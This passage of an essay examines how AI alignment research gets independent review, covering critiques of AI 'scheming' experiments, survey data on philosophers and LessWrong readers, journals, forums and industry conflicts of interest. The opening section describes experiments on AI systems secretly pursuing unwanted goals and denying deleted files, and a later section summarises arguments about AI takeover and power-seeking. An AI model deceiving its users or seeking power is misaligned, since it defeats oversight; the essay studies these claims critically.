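The most specific complaint about research practice concerns experiments on AI "scheming", which test whether a system will secretly pursue goals its users do not want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare these experiments to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They note, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that "a small set of overlapping authors" wrote most of the papers claiming that AI systems misbehave in this way. These authors belong to a close community that has argued that extremely capable AI may arrive soon. Summerfield and colleagues think that sincerely worried researchers may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and that their peers are unlikely to correct them because they share the worry.

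They also criticise weak controls. Controls are the comparisons that let a researcher rule out more ordinary explanations. Suppose an AI system deletes a file and then denies it in 20% of trials. To judge whether this is deception, the researcher also needs to know how often the system wrongly denies harmless actions that it has no reason to hide. If that rate is also 20%, the system is probably unreliable, and the denials are no evidence of a hidden motive. If it is 2%, the denials are ten times as common when there is something to hide, and the suspicion of deception is much better founded.

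Shared beliefs could damage an experiment even if everyone involved is honest and careful. A researcher who expects deception may not think of running a second set of trials, and a reviewer who shares that expectation may not ask for them, though a sceptical reviewer probably would.

Overlapping authorship does not show that this has happened in any particular paper. In a new specialty, the same few people will write most of the papers whether their work is good or bad. Readers can check for missing controls directly, and a well-controlled experiment is no worse because its authors know each other. Summerfield and colleagues mention the authors' ties as a reason to check more carefully. The journalist Sigal Samuel explained in Vox that they want more rigour because they take the risks seriously.

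### Is the complaint out of date?

One reader of the magazine article wrote to Transformer that most of its criticism was a few years out of date. The reader said that safety programmes had recruited mostly among rationalists and effective altruists because few other people were interested before ChatGPT, but that they now recruit outside those circles. Another reader wanted a more balanced article and pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had offered £15 million in grants and could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. The same reader said that most participants in MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, publish at major conferences.

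The article reports that applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. So the field is much less isolated than it was when Open Philanthropy struggled to find reviewers for MIRI. But newcomers may not bring independent views, since much of the money for MATS comes from donors close to effective altruism and established researchers teach its participants. Government grants to academics who already have their own methods are more likely to produce real disagreement.

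The reader who called the criticism out of date also asked whether academics were any less insular, and doubted that they would do better in a fair comparison. The critics have not answered this reasonable challenge. The behaviourists in Mahoney's experiment had their own journal and their own blind spots. Every specialty starts with a few people who know each other, and early alignment researchers could not realistically have waited for outsiders to take an interest. That explains why the ties exist, but a mistake in a shared assumption is still as hard to notice in a young field as in an old one, and an older field usually has more rivals eager to point it out.

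Some readers defended the field, but one who runs an AI safety programme agreed that researchers hurry to make progress within existing approaches and spend too little time checking their assumptions. A blunter commenter welcomed the insularity, arguing that academics accomplish little and that difficult things get done by small, closed groups.

### Does paying for criticism change decisions?

Effective altruists pay people to criticise them, which few academic fields do, and this shows that they want more than agreement. Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviews of MIRI and of Carlsmith's report, and effective altruists have run contests for criticism. After reading Cremer's post, MacAskill apologised for what she and Kemp had been through. He offered to fund or otherwise support detailed criticism of effective altruism and its focus on the far future, and asked for suggestions.

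Paying for criticism is easier than acting on it. The 2016 reviews probably affected Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI, which was much smaller than the amount it had considered. Cremer's proposals have had less visible effect. With Kemp's help, she drew up a list of reforms for EA institutions. For the ideas she was most confident about, she wanted to hire someone full-time to work out the options and put one into practice. In *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows*, written after FTX collapsed, a writer whom journalists had quoted alongside her was surprised at how little public discussion there had been of adopting her proposals. That is one person's impression, and leaders may have discussed the reforms in private.

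These two cases fit the anonymous critics' distinction between shallow and deep criticism. Open Philanthropy could act on the reviews of MIRI by writing a smaller cheque, whereas Cremer was asking funders to give up some of their power. But these are only two cases, and people can reject a reform because it is a bad idea. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) discusses her proposals and lists a reply titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". If that is right, members of the movement have no claim to vote on how donors spend their money. Even then, donors would have a selfish reason to protect critics, who may be the only people willing to tell them that a grant was wasted.

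## Publications, beliefs and jobs: how far apart the two fields are

Krueger and Saphra described how academics felt about alignment research, but neither counted anything. Surveys, co-authorship records and lists of jobs are cruder than testimony, but they give some idea of how far alignment research is from academic philosophy and whether the two are getting closer.

### Newcomb's problem in two communities

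In October 2020, the organisers of the PhilPapers survey invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to answer up to 100 questions. About 23% completed the survey. One question was whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, where CDT and FDT give different answers. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards one box and 39% towards two. Another 714 people, 40% of all participants, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

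*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, shows that the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem much more strongly than philosophers overall. LessWrong readers favoured taking one box, by an even larger margin, in the site's own 2012 survey.

| Group | Year | Answers | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
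| Decision theorists among them | 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| LessWrong readers | 2012 | 857 | 85% | 9% |

The LessWrong figures leave out people who gave no answer or did not understand the problem, to make them more comparable with the philosophers' figures. In a separate poll, most LessWrong readers said they were at least 99% confident in one-boxing.

The comparison is rough because the surveys were eight years apart and LessWrong readers volunteered for theirs. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) shows how much turnout varies, with 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. But volunteering alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 9% and 73%.

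On this question the decision theorists are the unusual group. In 1974, after a column that gave arguments for both sides, *Scientific American* invited its readers to send in their choices, and 483 of the 652 who replied (74%) said they would take one box. The gap between decision theorists and LessWrong doesn't follow from a general difference in outlook. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, two-boxers were more likely than one-boxers to be atheists and to think that the mind is physical. Both views are popular on LessWrong, so its readers' other opinions would probably have led someone to expect them to take two boxes, not one.

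Yudkowsky and Soares published their theory between the two PhilPapers surveys. In 2009, 26% of 31 decision theorists favoured one box and 61% favoured two. In 2020, 23% of 22 decision theorists at comparable departments favoured one box and 73% favoured two. These results show no sign of a large shift towards LessWrong's preference for one box, but a modest shift could easily be hidden because the samples are tiny and the wording of the answers changed a little.

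### What this does to a referee's first reaction

If an editor sent a paper defending FDT to two randomly chosen decision theorists, the chance that at least one was a two-boxer would be 93% (1 − 0.27²), based on the 2020 figures. For two randomly chosen LessWrong readers, it would be 17% (1 − 0.91²).

Yudkowsky and Soares count one-boxing as a success for their theory, and most LessWrong readers would agree before reading any further. A two-boxing referee already believes that the theory gets the most famous case in the subject wrong. He will probably look harder for a mistake in the argument, as Mahoney's behaviourists did with results they disliked, and he may be right to do so. Authors can reduce this disadvantage by starting from cases that two-boxers also find awkward, as Levinstein and Soares did.

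Four in ten philosophers gave no opinion on Newcomb's problem, so a referee from another part of philosophy may not see why the question matters. An author writing for a general journal may have to persuade that referee that it does, and also convince another that her answer is not absurd.

### Consequentialism and thinking machines

The two communities are also far apart in ethics. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 31% of 1,741 philosophers accepted or leaned towards this view, but only 21% did so without also endorsing a rival. Rethink Charity surveyed effective altruists in 2019 and found that 81% identified with consequentialism. Rethink Charity received 2,513 valid responses, but it recruited largely through media connected with the movement and warned that the sample was not random. It also left respondents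 to decide what "consequentialism" meant.

LessWrong readers fall in between. In the site's 2011 survey, 62% were consequentialists. The share was the same in *2022 Survey Results*, although it represented only 111 people.

This gap probably matters less for alignment research than the one over Newcomb's problem. It affects arguments about how much society should sacrifice to make extinction slightly less likely, since a consequentialist is more willing to let enormous future benefits outweigh other duties. But it has no bearing on whether a proof about logical uncertainty works, and ethics was not the main thing that divided Carlsmith from the philosophers who reviewed his report.

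Philosophers' views on machine minds may cause more friction. John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Of the 1,031 philosophers who gave a view on this case in 2020, 67% thought there was no understanding in the room and 18% thought there was. A referee in the majority may object to a paper that freely describes what a model "believes" or "wants". But only 27% of philosophers surveyed rejected the idea that some future AI systems would be conscious, while 39% accepted or leaned towards it. They gave these answers two years before ChatGPT, and some will have changed their minds.

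### Who writes with whom

Nobody seems to have measured how often alignment researchers and philosophers write papers together. The nearest study is about AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve large conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. They define "safety" as work on very capable systems, deceptive behaviour and existential risk, and "ethics" as work on present harms, such as social bias.

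Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. How much separation this shows depends on the fields' relative sizes. If people chose co-authors at random, about half of all collaborations would stay within one field when the fields were equally large, and 82% would when one had nine times as many people as the other. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, and when Roytburg and Miller removed a few well-connected people from the network, the separation grew sharply.

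In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) use "safety" much more broadly. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a lot of work on practical problems with existing systems, such as making models hard to trick and working out how they reach their answers. They object to treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk because this puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons.

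By their definition, AI safety is a normal part of computer science, and much of it has been peer-reviewed. But a review of mostly peer-reviewed papers would miss most essays on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so it cannot show how much work never reaches a journal or conference. Neither study includes much philosophy, so at most they show that "AI safety" may be close to academia or far from it, depending on which papers one counts.

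Philosophers have begun to publish on the subject in their own journals. *Philosophical Studies* has devoted a special issue to AI safety. There is now a specialist journal, *Philosophy of AI*, whose first volume includes a long argument between university philosophers and a researcher outside academia.

### Philosophers argue for doom, and a consultant for alignment

The volume opens with "AI Survival Stories", a paper by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population or a permanent loss of control over our future, within the next few thousand years. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways this could happen. Scientists may hit a technical barrier,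 governments may ban further research, powerful systems may have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or we may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They then raise difficulties for all four.

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc of the research consultancy Arb Research replies only to their case against well-behaved goals. They had argued that companies will build AI workers to serve some people at the expense of others, which will bring these systems into conflict with humans. Svarc answers that nation-states also pursue long-term goals and favour their own citizens, but we would still want to hear how the resulting conflict leads to the end of humanity, for instance through nuclear weapons and the people who control them. The comparison is limited because states are made up of people, and an AI system might not need any. But he is right that the step from conflict to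 destruction needs an argument.

Cappelen and his colleagues had also appealed to instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Svarc points out that a father needs some power to look after his children, but it does not follow that he should always want more. To reach their conclusion, they would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, seeking power is an AI system's best option even when this destroys humanity. Thorstad found much the same gap in Carlsmith's report.

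Svarc's criticism of their evidence is the easiest to check. They doubted that current training methods, in particular reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could keep powerful systems safe. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn better ratings. Their evidence included a list of failures compiled at Google DeepMind. Svarc replies that half of the examples are older than RLHF and that many did not involve any reinforcement learning. They also cited a paper on systems that learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. In one example, a model meant to evaluate an expression first asks the user a needless question. The researchers had designed many of their examples to produce such failures, and warned that the examples were weak evidence of how often such failures happen in practice. Svarc grants that more worrying cases exist and that someone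 could build a better argument on them.

He argues only that these objections should not greatly lower anyone's confidence that powerful AI could be safe, not that it will be. Someone who began with little confidence can accept most of what he says and still be worried.

In this exchange, three professional philosophers defended the gloomier view and the outsider accused them of jumping to catastrophic conclusions, the opposite of what the usual story about the two communities would predict. The exchange also shows that a philosophy journal will publish a critic without a university post when his arguments take a form philosophers recognise.

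The journal also has ties between its advisers and its authors. Löhr (2025), in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*, describes its review as double-blind and thanks an advisory board of eight, three of whom, including Cappelen, wrote for the first volume. New journals often begin this way because their founders ask people they know, and the overlap is easy to see from the editorial. But a reader who thinks less of alignment research because its authors and reviewers know each other should notice the same thing here. Löhr lists four responses to "AI Survival Stories", which Cappelen co-wrote, and a reply by its authors, so at least that paper received plenty of public criticism.

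### Two Oxford institutes close

For almost twenty years, the Future of Humanity Institute was the clearest example of an alignment group inside a philosophy department. By the institute's account, it faced growing administrative obstacles within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020 onward. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

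That account comes from the people who lost the dispute, but they did not put all the blame on the faculty. In the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, admitted that it had invested too little in university politics and in a stable relationship with the faculty.

The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, where Tarsney and Thorstad had worked, closed in 2025. Academic philosophers there studied questions that effective altruists cared about and published in ordinary journals. Philosophers can still do this work elsewhere, but both of the places in Oxford where they were most likely to run into people from the alignment community have now closed.

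### Wei Dai asks where the philosophers are

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong, published a list of problems in AI alignment for philosophers to work on. Six years later, he wrote on the EA Forum that a few philosophers had called the list helpful, but he knew of no concrete results. Amanda Askell, at Anthropic, was the only philosopher he could name who worked closely with alignment researchers. He compared AI companies' alignment teams to people building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists.

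One philosopher replied that 99% of his profession had never heard of these possibilities and would be unlikely to change their life's work if they had. He guessed that about 50 philosophers engaged with effective altruism or AI safety. Some of them had not seen Dai's list or doubted that working on it was the best use of their time. The rest had little reason to think anybody would use their answers. In his view, a philosopher who solved one of the problems would still have to meet the right people and persuade them to read the solution.

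Another, who had left philosophy to work on AI safety full-time, said that academics already study many of the problems on Dai's list and have large literatures on decision theory, ethics in an infinite universe, combining different people's preferences and what makes something a reason to act. Anyone who wants to contribute has to read at least ten papers on each question, and probably many more, then write something as long as a book, and even then will convince few colleagues. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters* trying to settle the foundations of ethics, and most philosophers did not accept his conclusions. In some areas, including decision theory, proofs show that every possible answer has some unpleasant consequence, and philosophers disagree about which one to tolerate.

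It is a good answer to the suggestion that philosophers have neglected these subjects. Schwarz had made a similar complaint about the FDT manuscript. But it also supports Dai's worry. If philosophers have studied the questions for so long without agreeing, companies may build very powerful systems before anyone knows the answers. Dai took this as a reason to slow down.

The former philosopher was more hopeful. He wanted developers to build obedient assistants with no philosophical views of their own to impose. People could ask such an assistant for every position on a question, the best objections to each and the replies to those objections. Dai answered that the number of arguments grows exponentially, and that people who have read the same literature already draw opposite conclusions from it. He also thought that many users would be tempted to let the AI decide for them. The two disagree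 about whether philosophers are held up mainly by a shortage of labour, which AI could relieve, or by differences in judgement that more arguments would not resolve. Parfit's experience suggests that differences in judgement are the main obstacle, at least in ethics.

In another discussion, Dai accused philosophers of underestimating how hard their subject is, because they rarely attack their own ideas or admit defeat. Goldstein, who co-wrote "AI Survival Stories", thought most academics took the difficulty seriously and that their confident tone was a convention. He had himself given up a research programme on meaning in language after losing faith in its advantages. A second academic said that philosophers often abandon a theory when the problems pile up, but that Dai seldom saw this because few people would read a paper that only withdrew an earlier one. Someone who knows the field through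 its publications will therefore think philosophers more stubborn than they are. Alignment researchers may look humbler partly because they can post their doubts on a forum.

Goldstein also said that many philosophers he knew in AI safety would welcome a pause in AI development but did not call for one, because they expected that doing so would achieve nothing and use up their influence. Dai worried that such silence makes a common opinion look rare.

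### Philosophers at AI companies

Dai would have less trouble finding names today. In March, Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) listed four philosophers at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind. In July it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". The list is incomplete, and readers supplied many more names from other companies, think tanks and government offices.

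The two companies' ten hires are still very few, equivalent to about one in 770 of the 7,685 philosophers the PhilPapers organisers had identified to survey. Not all philosophers in the industry work on alignment. Readers of Daily Nous mentioned a lawyer at Anthropic, a policy manager at Meta and someone who models chip designs. Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who occasionally consults, gives an AI system a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its reasoning and writes a report on how it did. This is close to refereeing, except that only the company reads the report.

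The press has made the trend sound larger. Steinbauer (2026), in the *News* column of the magazine *Philosophy Now*, reports on a "jobs bonanza" and says that American philosophy graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.1% in 2024, against 7% for computer science graduates. Those figures cover jobs of every kind, so they don't show how many philosophers AI companies hired. Kagan, in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, a guest post on Daily Nous, argues that the picture is more complicated and less clear than such stories suggest.

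A commenter on the site who was finishing a doctorate in AI ethics found that most jobs at AI firms required programming experience, which the degree had not provided. Some universities are trying to fill this gap. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes a nine-week summer programme that teaches graduate students in ethics and the philosophy of science how AI and computation work. Its students could go on to work at a company, or stay in philosophy and become the kind of referees that Open Philanthropy struggled to find in 2016.

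Whether hiring brings the fields together depends on what the philosophers do afterwards. Lederman says he will continue to teach at New York University, where his students can learn about alignment from someone who works on it. David Kinney worked at Google while holding university posts. Others leave academia, as Lisa Miracchi Titus did when she gave up a tenured position for Meta. Long before the current boom, the company Cycorp hired philosophers to translate common sense into formal logic. One of them, Tim O'Keefe, stayed for a year and now works on ancient philosophy. Cycorp needed someone who could teach logic and had no need to take an interest in the rest of philosophy.

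Hiring also reduces the number of independent reviewers. If only about 50 philosophers engage with effective altruism or AI safety, and ten of them join two companies, a fifth of the people best able to review alignment research from outside now work for companies with a stake in the results. They may know more than before, since they can see unpublished systems and talk to the engineers, but they may also need permission to publish, as the former OpenAI employee described.

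Ben Levinstein was a university philosopher when he reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021. He and Carlsmith now both work at Anthropic. If he reviewed Carlsmith's next report, he would probably understand it better than most philosophers could, but he would be reviewing a colleague.

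## Ways of getting independent review, and how they have worked

Levinstein's move to Anthropic left one fewer philosopher to review the company's alignment research from outside. People who want independent review disagree about where to find reviewers, whether to pay them, whether they should sign their reviews, and whether academic journals are worth imitating.

### Journal referees or forum readers

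David Thorstad argued on his blog in 2023 that effective altruists should send much more of their work to journals with anonymous referees. He cited research which found that, among projects the NIH funded between 1980 and 2005, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. At four leading economics journals, papers with more favorable referee recommendations were later cited more. In a survey of researchers, 89% said that review had improved their last published paper.

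The evidence suggests that referees can recognise good work, but it has two limits. Citations come from the same profession as the referees, so a paper that makes a mistake common to the whole profession could still be cited often. A favourable recommendation also helps a paper get into a leading journal, where more people will read and cite it. The NIH comparison largely avoids this second problem, because every project in it received a grant.

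Thorstad was also unimpressed by the reviews that Open Philanthropy commissioned. He thought that academics would soften their criticism if the author knew who they were and most readers were committed effective altruists, though his own review of Carlsmith's report, which gave the lowest risk estimate of the twelve, shows that not all of them do. His stronger complaint was that commissioned reviewers can only offer an opinion, whereas a journal's referees can hold up a paper until the author fixes it. He had never heard of Open Philanthropy abandoning a report because of bad reviews.

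Wei Dai, in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, argued the opposite from his experience of LessWrong. An editor shows a manuscript to a few referees, but on a forum every specialist can see all the new work in the field. If one of them comments on a promising idea, others will look at it. Dai also thought that people comment more carefully in public, because a foolish comment damages their reputation. Thorstad wants anonymity so that reviewers can speak without fear of retaliation. Both effects are plausible, since people who sign their reviews have reason to be more careful but also to hold back criticism.

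Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a specialist has a 20% chance of finding a good but unusual idea promising, and a 5% chance of thinking the same of a bad one. If fifteen specialists read the idea on a forum and judge it independently, the chance that at least one is impressed is 96% for a good idea (1 − 0.8¹⁵) and 54% for a bad one (1 − 0.95¹⁵). If a journal needs two referees to be impressed, it accepts 4% of the good ideas and 0.25% of the bad ones. The forum finds nearly all the good ideas, but the fact that at least one reader was impressed is weak evidence that an idea is good, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Acceptance by the journal is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 16, but the journal rejects 96% of the good ideas.

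The forum's advantage depends on fifteen specialists reading the post, and some of Dai's readers doubted that they would. One said that academics had given up sorting serious work from cranks because it takes so much effort, and that he had stopped doing it on LessWrong too. Dai suggested that busy academics could read only posts with many votes or with praise from people they trust. But then they would no longer be judging independently, and a good post that nobody noticed early on would stay unnoticed. Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready* (2016) similarly objects that without journals, popularity would decide what people read. Prestigious journals favour famous names too, but an unknown author can still get published in them.

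Another reader of Dai's post had published a journal article, and two anonymous referees had found important flaws in it. He thought they would probably have ignored the article if he had posted it on a forum. The journal required them to look for problems and write a couple of pages each.

A commenter on the EA Forum said in 2026 that several effective altruist organisations that had tried journals found conventional peer review slow and had trouble finding referees who knew the subject. He recalled, though he warned that he might be wrong, that MIRI had been disappointed with *Cheating Death in Damascus* because getting it into a good journal took a long time and didn't improve the substance much or bring much prestige. If he is right, the experience did little to persuade others at MIRI to write another such paper, even though this one is the best evidence that philosophers will publish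 a defence of FDT.

Philosophy journals are also under more strain than when Thorstad wrote. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals and that referees have submitted reports written by AI. An author may therefore wait months for a review and receive one written by AI rather than by an expert.

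Dai did not want alignment researchers to copy academia even where it works. He feared that if they rewarded people for publishing in journals, they would soon be counting papers and citations, as universities do. He preferred a mixture of institutions that would not all have the same blind spots. He also thought online discussion worked partly because no money depended on it, and warned funders against basing grants on it. Keeping grants independent of online discussion is hard now that alignment research has large funders with links to the people who use the forums.

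Journal review and online criticism are compatible, since readers can still criticise a paper online after a journal publishes it. The statistics blog post *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020) credits anonymous review with letting outsiders in and keeping some insiders out, unlike "pal review", in which friends do each other favours. But it also describes the real alternative to peer review as criticism after publication, rather than a return to the old boys' network.

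### A physicist checks the AI 2027 forecast

Criticism of *AI 2027* in 2025 is one of the best examples of what Dai had in mind. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the economy within a year or two. The AI Futures Project wrote it and published it with research appendices and code for simulating when the first "superhuman coder" might arrive. The group said that hundreds of people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed the text, though some had seen only parts of it. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

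On 19 June, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), who works as a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It attacks the part of the *AI 2027* research that forecasts when superhuman coders will arrive. He had intended to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for it to be proved wrong, but it kept spreading, so he read the code.

One of the two forecasting methods starts from the length of task that an AI system can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The modellers set this at 15 minutes at the start of the simulation. In one version, the length doubles every few months. In another, which they called "superexponential" and thought about equally likely, it doubles after 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time needed for an endless series of doublings is therefore

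4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The forecast task length becomes infinite after three years and nine months, whatever the starting length and however hard the job of a superhuman coder is. When a Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year and 2035 as the median. With a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months, it would take more than 13 years just to get from 15 billionths of a second back to 15 minutes.

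titotal accepted that a curve which breaks down eventually can still be a reasonable approximation for a few years. But he thought the modellers needed strong reasons for choosing this one, and that they didn't have them. They had not explained why they chose 10%, and they had used exactly that figure in every simulation, although it affects the result more than almost anything else in the model.

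He also found that one of the modellers' arguments supports the opposite conclusion. They had said that companies now release models sooner after finishing them, and that taking this into account would make progress look more superexponential. But suppose two models come out 24 months apart, and the company finished the older one seven months before its release and the newer one a month before. It then finished them 30 months apart, so progress between them was slower than the release dates suggest.

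Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who built the model, checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He agreed to remove the argument about release dates and make several other changes to the write-up. An updated model went online on 8 June, while titotal was still working on his post, and allowed for uncertainty about the 10% figure. titotal thought it dealt with some of his objections but not most. Lifland disagreed with him about method, and the modellers replied that theirs was still the least bad model of AI timelines they knew of. That is a fair defence of publishing it, though people who saw only the finished scenario may not have realised how modest the claim was.

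Other readers then reviewed titotal's critique. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks him for the substance but objects to the word "bad" in his title and to how closely he expected the curves to match past data. *The practical value of flawed models* describes having already played with the simulation and turned off the superexponential curve because it looked suspicious, without noticing how strange it was. titotal also made at least one slip. He wrote that, on the modellers' assumptions, going from one-month to two-month tasks would be 60% easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. It would be about 40% easier, because there are about five doublings between a day and a month, and 0.9⁵ is 0.59. This doesn't affect his argument, and he had warned readers that blog posts are full of errors.

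He was only partly an outsider. He did the work in his spare time and disagreed with the authors about how soon AI would become very powerful. But he posted the critique on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and he corresponded with the authors, whom he found helpful and kind. He said he was no expert on AI, but his experience of computer modelling was enough to find a problem that hundreds of earlier reviewers had either missed or failed to get fixed. Since he writes under a pseudonym, readers have to take his word for his background.

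Titotal chose *AI 2027* because it was famous. A forecast with a few hundred readers might contain the same mistake and never attract a physicist with weeks to spend checking it. Forum criticism therefore works best as a check on influential work, which is also the work that most needs checking. But the scenario had already reached a huge audience by the time he published his criticism.

### Paying an expert to read the draft

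An organisation can pay reviewers instead of waiting for volunteers. In May 2026 an EA Forum user proposed this in *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*. He also wanted experts to read research proposals, so that they could catch mistakes before anyone had spent months on a project.

His main example was METR, the organisation that measured the task lengths that *AI 2027* relied on. He said METR had estimated, rather than timed, how long people take to do many of its longer tasks, and that an outside reviewer would have made METR say so clearly. A commenter thought he had gone too far in accusing effective altruists of relying on misinformation, and noted that he had not published his objections to METR in a peer-reviewed journal either.

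He had originally recommended a commercial service, apparently from the academic publisher Wiley, that promised reviews within ten days. Clara Torres Latorre, a mathematics researcher, was doubtful. Journals usually give her 60 to 90 days for a review, and the whole process takes at least six months. Her last review had taken her 10 to 15 hours, which she valued at $300 to $500, so the $150 to $250 under discussion seemed too little to attract a good reviewer. She then found no address on the company's website and no sign of a link to Wiley. He had trusted a chatbot that told him they were the same company. He apologised and corrected the post, and said the general idea did not depend on that company.

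An unpaid reader commented on a post about the need for paid review and caught a mistake in it. However, anyone suspicious enough to check for a few minutes could have found that mistake, and the same commenters might have missed a subtle error in a proof.

Finding reviewers is harder than paying them. Another commenter thought Torres Latorre's figure was too low and endorsed an estimate of up to $4,200 for three reviewers. Even that is less than 1% of the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2016. But Open Philanthropy had trouble finding reviewers for MIRI's paper on self-reasoning.

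Paying an expert can also give her a reason to please whoever hired her, if she hopes for more work, so it matters whether that is the author's organisation or somebody else. The Unjournal, an organisation within effective altruism, commissions outside experts to evaluate research and publishes their evaluations. The author therefore doesn't choose the reviewers and can't quietly ignore an unfavourable evaluation. But The Unjournal works mainly in economics and policy, where there are plenty of academics to ask. It would have fewer reviewers to choose from for a paper on logical induction, and its staff might know many of the authors through effective altruism.

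Someone also has to act on the review. One commenter pointed out that the academics Open Philanthropy hired were not always enthusiastic about its reports, and that Open Philanthropy did not always change anything in response. A journal editor decides whether an author has dealt with a criticism, but an organisation that commissions a review of its own work decides this for itself, unless it agrees in advance to publish the review or to let someone else judge the revision.

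### A journal for work that fits nowhere else

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to combine paid reviewers with an editor's authority. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, want to publish theoretical work that deserves closer checking than a blog post gets but is unlikely to suit a machine learning conference. Their examples include the theory of agents and mathematical proofs about safety. MIRI complained about the same gap in 2016.

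They plan to pay referees and name them. The referees of each accepted paper will also write a short guide explaining who the paper is for, what it contributes and what its weaknesses are. That could be more useful to readers than acceptance alone. "Inductive Coherence", for example, might appear with a note that its theorems are correct but nobody knows how good the program's early estimates are, so readers could decide whether that matters to them.

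MacKinlay and Riedel also want software to look for checkable errors, suggest referees and compare the referees' comments with what the paper says. They hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. When they announced the journal, they expected the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest and had enough money for the first year.

The journal's organisers had no firm plans to publish philosophy. A reader argued that most of the important questions about alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would accept very speculative work. The organisers answered that publishing in fields with less objective standards could damage a new mathematical journal's reputation, even if its standards only seemed to have slipped. They said they might add a philosophy section later and invited readers to suggest examples of good work of this kind. The reader suggested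 an early paper by Yudkowsky on decision theory. A paper like the one Schwarz refereed could therefore be too unconventional for a philosophy journal, and this journal might also find it too philosophical.

The journal will probably draw many of its referees from the community it serves. Its editorial board is to consist of respected alignment researchers, and two of its four advisers work at Google DeepMind. A third, Geoffrey Irving, used to work there and is now at the UK's AI Security Institute. The fourth, Scott Aaronson, is an academic computer scientist who has done safety research at OpenAI. They know the subject well, but they could not easily find a referee with no link to them or to a major AI company.

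When a reader asked whether AI companies might fund the journal, the organisers said the risk of bias was too high. They thought accepting such money would require a disclosure on every paper by a company's employee, and rules to keep editors and referees with a conflict away from that paper. But the journal would need those rules anyway, because a referee from DeepMind has the same conflict when reviewing a DeepMind researcher's paper whether or not the company is a donor.

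Naming the referees lets readers see when a paper's author and referee work together. It may also discourage criticism. In a field of only a few hundred people, the author may later referee the referee's work or help decide on her next grant. A journal could pay and name the referees who recommend publication and offer anonymity to those who recommend rejection, though an author could often guess who the anonymous referees were.

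### An open letter about industry money

Philosophers have recently started to worry about their own ties to industry. In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose such ties. Their *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* explains that philosophy has almost no disclosure rules because companies used to have little reason to pay philosophers. Now technology companies fund laboratories, fellowships and consulting work in the ethics of AI.

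They compare this with what tobacco companies did to science. Without paying anyone to lie, a company can fund honest research on questions that suit it, such as the benefits of exercise if it sells sugary drinks, until the literature as a whole is misleading.

*An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, posted on Leiter Reports, covers any tie that might reasonably appear to relate to the research. This includes financial ties, such as jobs, consulting fees, grants and investments, as well as current or former affiliations, unpaid work, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. Authors would fill in a standard checklist, and the journal would publish the answers with the paper. O'Connor and Callender also want journals to add disclosures to papers they have already published, and to correct or even retract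 a paper if its author has hidden a conflict.

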